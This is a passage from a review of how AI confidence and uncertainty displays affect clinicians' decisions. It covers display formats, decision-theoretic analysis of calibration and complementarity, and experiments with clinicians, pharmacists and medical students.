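The percentage, verbal label, traffic light and icon array all give the chance of one event, so somebody has to choose the event before the doctor sees the display. The error bar, band and dot plot show the range of possible scores, so a doctor can still use them if the cutoff they care about is 18 instead of 20.

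*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) advises designers to put the model's confidence beside the prediction or draw it over the prediction, because a confidence value means little on its own. One of its examples is DITTO, a treatment-planning tool that draws a shaded area over a patient's predicted survival. Other tools replace the single answer with a list of possible diagnoses or a message that the model abstains.

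### Percentages, icon arrays and words

A percentage is compact and exact, but doctors can respond differently to the same one. Hekler and Buettner point out that one doctor may find a confidence score of 0.7 reliable enough and another may not, depending on their experience, their tolerance of risk and the clinical situation. A bare percentage also leaves out the group it refers to. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people understand "20 out of 100 people like you" more easily than "20%", partly because the phrase names the group.

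An icon array shows those 100 people as icons. It helps people judge proportions, even if they are poor with numbers, but it seems less useful for showing that the risk itself is uncertain. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) gave 1,300 UK residents a genetic report that stated cancer risks as ranges, such as 65–79%. Some read text alone, and the others also saw an array that marked the range with shaded icons, a gradient or arrows. The format had no overall effect, although people who saw an array took in the breast cancer message slightly better than those who read text alone. *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* describes workshops on dementia risk where participants often found icon arrays confusing and line plots too complex. Their favourite was a doughnut chart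 with the percentage in the middle.

Verbal labels are harder to interpret consistently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier studies of how people translate such words into numbers. In one study the average for "likely" was 72%, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. According to reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), each person tends to be fairly consistent, but one person's "likely" may start at 50% and another's at 75%. Patients often overestimate small risks that are described in words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, whose average estimate of the chance of a side effect was 34% when it was called "common" and 8% when they saw the equivalent number.

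Clinicians interpret words differently too. In *Communication in radiology*, radiologists and referring physicians at a cancer centre rated how certain various phrases sounded. The two groups gave "suggestive of" almost the same average rating, 7.8 and 7.6, but individual ratings of the phrases varied widely. A surgeon may therefore understand a phrase in a report differently from the radiologist who wrote it.

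A table that defines each probability word only slightly reduces the inconsistency in how people interpret them, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People also underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones when these are expressed in words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers often ignore such tables. One of the formats they tested on 924 people puts the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", so that readers don't have to look it up.

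### Error bars and dot plots

An error bar shows the two ends of an interval but not how likely the values between them are. Some people treat every value inside the bar as equally likely and values outside it as impossible or nearly so. If the man's doctor treated all scores from 18 to 26 as equally likely and all others as impossible, she would put his chance of scoring below 20 at 25%, when it is 20%. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) explains that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how the method would perform over many repeated samples. Many people instead take it as the chance that the interval they are looking at contains the true value.

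Most experiments on these drawings used students or the general public. An exception is Frans, Hummelen and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*, who recruited 230 mental-health practitioners in the Netherlands and Norway. Nearly all were psychologists or remedial educationalists, and only 3% were psychiatrists. They saw reports from a screening test for personality dysfunction, in which patients with a true score above 60 belonged in a specialist department. Each practitioner saw five formats:

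- a sentence giving the ends of a 95% interval
- an error bar
- a violin plot, which is wider where the score is more likely to lie
- a diamond plot, which marks both a 68% and a 95% interval
- a quantile dot plot, in which each of 20 dots stands for a 5% chance

For each report, participants moved a slider to estimate the chance that the true score was above 60. They then chose a department and rated their confidence in the choice. At the end, they ranked the formats.

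| Format | Median overestimate of the chance | Ranked most understandable | Ranked least understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 points | 30% | 19% |
| Error bar | 7 points | 31% | 7% |
| Diamond plot | 8 points | 9% | 24% |
| Violin plot | 7 points | 10% | 24% |
| Dot plot | 1 point | 20% | 26% |

The dot plot gave the most accurate estimates by a clear margin, but more practitioners ranked it last than any other format. Those who preferred text or error bars often said they were used to them. Some also considered text more exact and objective, although the choice of a 95% interval over any other is arbitrary. A few complained that dots fell on the cut-off line, a flaw designers could fix.

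Practitioners chose the department with the shorter expected wait 72% of the time. More accurate estimates tended to accompany better choices, but the format made no measurable difference to practitioners' choices or confidence. Frans and colleagues suggest that the gains in accuracy were small and that the general clinic was the right choice for most patients. The waiting times they used also imply that the better choice changed at a probability of 14%, 25% or 50%, depending on the version of the task, so an error of 7 points mattered only for patients near one of those values. The format might matter more in a clinic with many such patients.

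Studies of the public have also tested whether it matters how uncertainty is drawn. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals, density curves, dot plots and animated samples. Frans and colleagues report that dot plots again gave more accurate estimates than error bars but that, unlike in their own study, accurate estimates did not go with better decisions.

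*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) had 445 people predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Seeing an AI prediction helped them a lot, and also seeing its uncertainty helped slightly more. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the uncertainty appeared as a needle on a gauge or as dots, or whether people saw a single probability or a whole distribution. The researchers had used the known answers to check that the uncertainty estimates were good, which a clinic can't do for a new patient. The results suggest that the quality of an estimate may matter more than how it is drawn.

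### Bands, colour and blur

A shaded band suits a two-year forecast because it shows an interval at every point in time. But if the man's band widens steadily, its lower edge reaches 20 after about 17 months, and a doctor might take that as the time when he will need help, even though his chance of scoring below 20 at that point is only 5%.

Designers also choose how wide to make the band. A 90% band for the man extends well below the clinic's cut-off of 20, while a 50% band runs from about 20.4 to 23.6, so the same forecast looks worrying only with the wider band. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people made more cautious decisions with a 95% band than with a 50% band, probably because they checked whether the band crossed the cut-off line. Some people can't interpret a band without help. According to *Stakeholder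 engagement in methodological research*, the developers of a knee-replacement tool that forecasts pain and function a year ahead added a written explanation for this reason.

Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 900 members of the public, who played the operator of an electrical grid in an area at risk of wildfire. Each person saw a wind forecast with a 50% band and decided whether to shut off the power. Some charts also showed a rating of the forecasters' confidence, such as "low" or "high". A correct decision earned 5 cents, a shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. Leaving the power on earned more on average when the chance of dangerous wind was 25% or less, and shutting it off earned more when the chance was 50% or more.

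A "low" rating made people shut off the power more often when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, and less often when it was 50% or 75%. The payoffs depended only on that chance, so each time the rating moved people towards the choice that paid less. A "high" rating had little effect, and in the later experiments a "medium" rating often had about the same effect as "high". This suggests that adding a line such as "model confidence: low" can make people less decisive without indicating which choice is better.

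The same experiments tested ways of drawing the rating. Red, yellow and green affected decisions much as words did, but people associated the colours with danger even more than with uncertainty. On a clinical screen, a red light for an uncertain forecast could therefore look like a bad prognosis. A blurred band looks wider than a sharp one, so it appears to show a larger range. The researchers tried a dark "fog" around the band instead, but people associated it with danger more than they did a blurred icon. Frans and colleagues describe an earlier study in which teachers mostly found blur and shades of colour confusing when used to mark the error in a test score.

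None of the participants in the wildfire experiments were clinicians, but the effects may be similar in professionals. Fygenson and colleagues cite a study in which different displays affected experienced grid operators and the public in similar ways, although the operators tolerated much less risk overall.

### Showing why a model is uncertain

An interval from 18 to 26 shows how uncertain the man's forecast is but not why, and the reason for the uncertainty often determines what the doctor should do.

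A forecast may be uncertain because the patient is missing a test. If he hasn't had a brain scan, the software can run the forecast with a range of plausible scan results and measure how much it changes. If it changes by several points, the screen could show "main cause: no brain scan", and the doctor could order one. The patient may also be unusual, for instance because he has had a stroke and the developers left stroke patients out of the training data. That uncertainty is epistemic, and the doctor might ask a colleague. Or his tests may be complete and the data may include many patients like him, some of whom stayed at 25 while others fell to 18. Computer scientists call this overlapping classes when the outcomes are categories. That uncertainty is aleatoric, so repeating the same tests won't help much.

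Fan argues that clinicians should be able to see where uncertainty comes from, such as a problem with the data, and that the display should suggest a response, such as another test or a review. *Before the Clinic* (2025) proposes a simpler rule that aleatoric uncertainty marks a case that needs further evaluation, and epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the model to abstain.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides a model's uncertainty among its inputs. The method takes the reconstruction error, which can flag unusual patients, splits it by input and multiplies each part by that input's importance to the prediction. The sum is the overall uncertainty. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from "Smoker: yes" and 0.24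 from his sex. An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and said, "We must know how much he smokes." The display helped the oncologist find a useful question, although the score of 0.48 did not show what information was missing.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on five medical experts, who each looked at nine images of blood cells with the model's classification and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The researchers conclude that scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. But the uncertainty score was low in half of those 30 responses, and nobody saw the images without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores helped.

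The experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the model was right and fall when it was wrong and uncertain. When the model was wrong but had a low uncertainty score, the results were mixed. In four responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation of the uncertainty matched their own doubts about the image.

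### The objection to heat maps

An uncertainty heat map colours each part of a scan according to how unsure the model is about it. *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models for Brain Tumor* (2025) describes a program that draws a brain tumour in yellow and adds red in proportion to the uncertainty at each point, so that physicians "know where to check for problems". These maps look like saliency maps, but saliency maps mark the regions that influenced a prediction and do not show how confident the model is.

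Hekler and Buettner object that the uncertainty shown on a heat map often reflects gaps in the model's training or design, and that clinicians mistake these gaps for medical complexity. If the edge of a tumour is red, the tumour may blend into healthy tissue there, so that experts would also disagree about where it ends. But the edge may instead be clear to any radiologist, and the model may be uncertain because the scan came from a type of machine that was not in its training data. The red looks the same in both cases, so a doctor who mistakes the second for the first might order a scan or biopsy that the patient doesn't need.

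They don't cite a measurement of how often this happens. A radiologist who can see the edge clearly may ignore the red, so the risk is probably greatest where doctors can't check the model's reading themselves. Developers could draw separate maps for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but these would be only as reliable as the method that separates the two.

### Simple and graded displays

Supporters of simple displays argue that clinicians have little time. Hekler and Buettner argue that uncertainty information competes for limited working memory, and that physicians under pressure need guidance they can act on immediately. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse suggested traffic lights, and a junior doctor said that the tools people actually use are "the ones that require the least amount of effort".

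Simple categories can also make reports clearer. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* reclassified the wording of scan reports using defined levels of certainty, without reviewing the scans again, and the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. The paper recommends that radiologists use three levels of certainty, but it did not test whether this would improve surgeons' decisions.

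Supporters of graded displays reply that uncertainty has no natural steps. If amber starts at 25%, patients with risks of 24% and 26% get different colours although they hardly differ, while patients at 26% and 49% may get the same colour. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) uses the term "cliff effect" for a similar problem with confidence intervals. A doctor in the interviews about alerts asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with intervals, instead of a bare score. Researchers have since compared binary and continuous displays directly for Alzheimer's forecasts.

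A cut-off is accurate if the right action changes at that point. If a clinic offers help at home to everyone with at least a 25% risk of scoring below 20, its staff can use a light that turns amber at 25% to see who should get the offer. But many decisions have no shared threshold. Hekler and Buettner note that doctors in an emergency may have to accept more uncertainty than would be acceptable for a planned operation. Patients also differ in the risk at which they would choose a biopsy. For these decisions, a graded display lets the doctor and patient apply their own threshold instead of the one someone else chose for a traffic light.

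## What decision theory says a confidence display can achieve

A confidence display can help a patient only if it leads someone to act differently. With a few assumptions about what the doctor knows, we can use decision theory to calculate how much better an ideal doctor would do with the display than without it.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Above this treatment threshold, the expected benefit of treatment is greater than the expected harm. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat if a streptococcal infection seems likely enough. The threshold depends on two quantities:

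threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, with a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

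Suppose the treatment threshold is 10% and a doctor puts the patient's risk at 30%. A confidence display has value for this decision only if it might move her estimate below the threshold, for example to 5%. If it can only move her estimate to 15% or 45%, she treats the patient anyway, however accurate the display is. The same reasoning applies when there is nothing to treat. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the term "decision threshold", which also covers telling a patient about an untreatable disease or referring the patient to a specialist.

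If a doctor has to decide immediately, she should make the same decision whether the risk is exactly 30% or equally likely to be 10% or 50%, because the expected benefit is the same. The range around the estimate matters more when she can gather further information first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a test is available, the single treatment threshold is replaced by two. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

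*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have no agreed way to set these thresholds. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. The same display may therefore change the decision for one patient but not for another with the same risk.

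### One hundred cases

In an example with invented figures, an AI and two clinicians each diagnose the same 100 patients. The AI has high confidence in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them. It has low confidence in the other 40 and is right in 23. Clinician A is right in 75% of each group. Clinician B is also right in 75% of cases overall, but the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for her, so she is right in 85% of the high-confidence group and 60% of the low-confidence group.

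| Correct diagnoses | 60 high-confidence cases | 40 low-confidence cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Clinician A alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Clinician A, following the AI only when it is confident | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Clinician B alone | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Clinician B, following the AI only when it is confident | 57 | 24 | 81 |

A clinician who knew only the overall totals would do best to follow the AI every time, which gives 80 correct diagnoses. With the display, clinician A reaches 87. She and the AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. Clinician B gains only one diagnosis over always following the AI, because the cases she takes over are also the hardest for her. If she were right in only 20 of those 40, the rule would give 77, and she would do better to always follow the AI.

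The gain therefore depends on the clinician and the AI failing on different cases. A hospital can't predict this gain from the overall accuracy of its doctors and the AI. It would need to know how well the doctors do on the cases where the AI has low confidence.

Evidence on whether people and AI fail on different cases is mixed, and the main studies come from outside medicine. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks identify objects in noisy images. The correlation between a person's and a network's underlying confidence scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions.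 Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also prove that someone who can assume only that an AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative can combine them with her own in a way that guarantees an improvement, provided that her errors and the AI's are not positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person, which the researchers describe as a move towards automation.

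### Conditions for a benefit

Clinician A benefits because the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, she has information the AI lacks, and she gives each source the right weight.

If the AI were equally accurate in both groups, at 80%, the display would do harm, because following the AI only when it was confident would give 48 + 30 = 78 correct diagnoses, two fewer than always following it.

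Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much the clinician's own information matters. In their example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%, which can be high enough to change treatment.

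If the doctor and the AI instead read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed that the two flags were independent would still put it at 83.1% and might treat a patient who was probably healthy. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They prove that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the information it adds to what the doctor already knows, minus the loss from misusing it. The total can be negative, so accurate advice can make decisions worse.

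There is some evidence that radiologists make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes work by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

An ideal user would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could always copy its answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested how far ordinary people fall short of this. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of a probability from GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than the AI, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and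 left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases improved accuracy very little.

This is clinician A's rule, except that nobody has to approve the AI's confident answers. It suggests that a confidence score may be more useful for deciding who handles a case than for showing to the doctor. But hospitals may not want an AI to decide alone, and showing people the probability did help when they had to make every decision. A three-level version, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best combination of people and AI was estimated to be only negligibly better than the AI alone, so displays may help less as models improve.

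### Overconfident and underconfident models

Suppose clinician A knows that she is right 75% of the time and follows the AI whenever it displays a higher confidence. A calibrated AI displays 95% for the 60 easier cases and about 58% for the other 40, so she follows it only on the 60 and gets 87 right. An overconfident AI might display 99% and 85%, so she follows it every time and gets 80 right. An underconfident AI might display 70% and 52%, so she never follows it and gets 75 right.

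All three models are equally accurate and rank the cases in the same order, so recalibration would restore the 87. Without recalibration, the clinician would have to learn from experience that 85% means something closer to 58%. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found both kinds of loss in an experiment. People followed wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected correct advice when it was underconfident, and their final decisions were worse in both cases.

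### Human-aligned calibration

Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good decisions. In another invented example, a doctor and an AI each estimate the risk of a disease for the same 100 patients:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 75 patients a 20% risk of having the disease, and 15 of them have it. She gives another 25 a 60% risk, and 15 of them have it. The AI's totals are the same. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the estimated risk is above 50%, each is right about 75 of the 100 patients. But if the doctor defers to whichever estimate is more confident, she is right about only 60. She and the AI disagree on 30 patients, all of whom have the disease.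 For each of them, the 20% estimate is the more confident one, since it implies an 80% chance that the patient is healthy, so she misses the disease.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate predictor, unless it practically always defers to the same predictor. The exception is a prediction of exactly 0% or 100%, which is safe to follow if it is calibrated. To do better reliably, the doctor needs independent predictions or data on how she and the AI perform together.

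Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational doctor who would treat a patient at one pair of estimates (the doctor's own and the AI's) would also treat if either estimate were higher. They prove that, even with a perfectly calibrated AI, every rule of this kind can fall short of the best possible one. In the table, the best rule of this kind is to diagnose the disease if either estimate is 60%, which gives 90 correct answers. To get all 100 right, the doctor would have to diagnose the disease when one estimate is 60% but not when both are. That rule could be correct if a harmless condition caused both the symptoms that worry the doctor and the scan pattern that raises the AI's score, but few doctors would guess it.

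Their solution is to make the AI's confidence "human-aligned", so that if the doctor and the AI both give one patient a higher estimate than another, that patient is at least as likely to have the disease. Developers can do this through multicalibration, here by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. In the example, the AI's scores of 20% and 60% become 0% and 100% when the doctor says 20%, and 100% and 0% when she says 60%. She can then get every case right by following the display.

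Real data would not give such clean results. The method also requires the doctor to record her own estimate before she sees the AI's, and developers need enough past outcomes at each level of her confidence, which is a serious obstacle for forecasts that take years to check.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the task with the best alignment. This is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and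 could change their guess.

When players' first guess was not the best one, the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw, so the groups also started with different information. The best score a rational player could have reached hardly differed between groups, so this limit does not explain the large difference in results. Multicalibration, the remedy a hospital could actually use, raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

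### Deliberately miscalibrated confidence

If people misuse accurate confidence figures, developers could display inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Suppose a clinician believes she is right 96% of the time but is actually right 75% of the time. She ignores a calibrated AI even when it displays 95%, and gets 75 out of 100 cases right. If the AI instead displays 99% for the easier cases and 80% for the others, she follows it only on the easier ones and gets 87 right. But a colleague who is also right 75% of the time, and knows it, would follow the AI in every case if shown the inflated figures, and would get 80 right instead of the 87 she gets with calibrated ones.

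Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested adjusted confidence figures on members of the public. They trained a model on thousands of responses to predict when people change their answers after seeing advice, which happened about half the time. They then used the model to find the adjustment that should produce the best final answers, which was to display higher confidence. In new tests, the inflated figures improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original figures.

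The gains were largest on tasks where the advice was 87% to 90% accurate and people alone had scored 64% to 71%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people in that position can improve by always following the AI. Anything that increased their reliance would probably have helped, so the result does not show that inflated confidence helps experts whose skill is close to the AI's. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test clinicians or study how people adapt over time.

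Understated confidence may help people learn to calibrate their own judgements. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer and practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw its original, underconfident probabilities, some saw recalibrated ones, and some saw only its yes-or-no answers. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the underconfident probabilities gave better-calibrated judgements. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups, so people who saw the underconfident probabilities learned to be less certain but gained no measurable advantage in telling the cells apart.

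The ethical objection to inflated figures is that they deceive the doctor. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. In a clinic, the doctor may repeat the figure to the patient or use it for another decision. If a toxic treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease exceeds 97%, an inflated figure of 99% would make it seem worthwhile when the true probability is 95%. Doctors who discovered the practice might also stop believing accurate figures. Human-aligned calibration largely avoids this objection because its figures are still meant to match how often the disease occurs.

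## Experiments that showed clinicians a confidence score

A confidence score helps clinicians if it leads them to follow an AI's advice more often when the advice is right and less often when it is wrong. The cleanest test gives two groups the same advice on the same cases and shows the score to only one. Seven experiments reported between 2024 and 2026 showed confidence information to clinicians or medical students, but only two, one with pharmacists and one with medical students, made roughly this comparison. In the other five, the score came with explanations or another cue, appeared only on later cases, or was part of every prediction. All seven used stored images or written cases.

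### Trust in uncertain predictions

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Each clinician judged ten images alone and then ten with each of four AI displays, always in the same order. The first display showed only the AI's classification. The second added a percentage for each category, the third added the location of the suspected tumour, and the fourth added areas of high and low confidence within the image. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

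For each image with advice, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI and their agreement with its suggestion on a scale up to 5. The researchers counted a top percentage of 90% or more as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence. They compared both with the images that had a classification but no score:

| Outcome | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
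| Trust | 3.03 | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | 3.22 | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Correct diagnoses | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Time per image | – | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |

The paper reports the changes as regression coefficients. The effect of low scores on trust was β = −0.163, a small drop of about 5% of the average rating.

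In the abstract, the researchers write that high scores "substantially increased trust" and caused over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. Their figures support neither claim. The rise in trust could easily be due to chance, and the accuracy results look like a misprint. The researchers report a 1.5-point fall in accuracy on images with high scores as significant, but an 8.7-point fall on images with low scores as not significant. Both can hardly be right, because the trust results suggest that the estimates for low and high scores are about equally precise. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, the results make sense, and accuracy fell on images with low scores but not measurably on those with high ones.

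Even the effect on trust may not come from the score. Images that get a low score are probably harder to read, so clinicians might trust the advice less and take longer on them even without seeing the score. The images without scores also always came earlier in the session. When a clinician agreed with the AI, the researchers recorded the AI's answer as the clinician's own, so accuracy was not measured separately from agreement.

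In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), participants judged the same images with and without confidence information, which largely avoided the problem of harder images. The 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, took part in 2022. Each looked at 15 images and decided whether they showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a mole. They did this first without AI, again at least two weeks later with an AI's diagnosis, and a third time with the diagnosis, an explanation and the AI's confidence in words. The explanation named visual characteristics of the lesion and outlined them on the image. The program wrote "strong evidence" beside a characteristic if its calibrated score was above 0.7 and "some evidence" if it was lower. The researchers counted a prediction as confident if at least one characteristic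 was marked "strong evidence".

With the confidence wording, clinicians' average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones, slightly higher than the 6.74 and 6.67 without it. The wording did not make clinicians more wary of uncertain predictions. Agreement with the AI did matter, as clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't.

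The phrase "some evidence" may be too mild to work as a warning. It also refers to a characteristic rather than the diagnosis. The program diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma characteristics, so a prediction could count as confident even if the evidence was strong for only one of them.

Clinicians saw the explanation and the wording together, so their effects cannot be separated. Adding both to the AI's diagnosis raised agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5%. The diagnosis alone had raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding both hardly changed it, to 73.2%. Agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, which could be due to chance.

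Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5% and decision confidence by 12.3%, but the averages for the two rounds imply that both rose by only about 3.5%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. This method exaggerates gains, because a move from 4 to 8 counts as +100% and a move from 8 to 4 as −50%. Either way, the clinicians became surer of their decisions without becoming measurably more accurate. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), does report that this kind of system improved accuracy.

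### Trust that changes from case to case

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) had thirty licensed US pharmacists check 100 photographs of filled medicine bottles against a reference image, with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. Half the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities for the AI's identification of the pill, which came from 50 runs of a network with dropout. A single green bar meant that the runs agreed, and a spread of colours meant that they didn't. After each decision, the pharmacists learned whether the bottle was correctly filled and rated their trust from "not at all" to "completely". Repeated ratings can show large swings in trust that a single average can hide.

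At the end of the session, trust was higher in the group with the histogram (p = 0.04). This p-value is from a one-tailed test, used here to test only for an increase in trust; a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, but this difference was not significant. With 15 people in each group, the data are compatible with the histogram changing average trust by anything from a decrease of about 6 points to an increase of about 20.

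The results for individual recommendations are more informative:

| AI's recommendation | Bottles | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct bottle | 60 | Rose more with the histogram |
| Rejected an incorrect bottle | 22 | Fell with the histogram, rose without it |
| Accepted an incorrect bottle | 2 | Fell more with the histogram |
| Rejected a correct bottle | 16 | Fell about equally in both groups |

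When the AI caught an incorrect bottle, 16 of the 22 histograms were spread out, and pharmacists lost trust in the system even though its warning was useful. When it accepted an incorrect bottle, an error that could give a patient the wrong drug, the histogram showed high certainty, so the display didn't warn pharmacists of the most dangerous errors. Trust dropped sharply after these errors, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. It dropped only because the pharmacists found out immediately that the AI had been wrong, whereas a doctor using a dementia forecast would have to wait years to find out.

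Kim and colleagues did not analyse accuracy or decision times, so the study cannot show whether the histogram helped anyone catch a wrong pill. The pharmacists' comments suggest it affected how they worked. One slowed down whenever red and yellow bars appeared, and another said red made them double-check. A third thought the histogram would be too much for people uncomfortable with statistics.

### Percentages and wrong advice

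In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same experiment. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China. Each student judged which of five drugs was best in 15 written cases, which gave 3,855 decisions. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. They earned more money the closer their points were to the correct answer.

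The researchers assigned students at random to one of four kinds of advice. Some saw a definite recommendation, such as "medication B", and others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Half of each group also saw an explanation. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, while the students had scored 62% on a test without it. Accuracy here means the average share of points on the correct drug after seeing the advice:

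| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Definite, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Percentages, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

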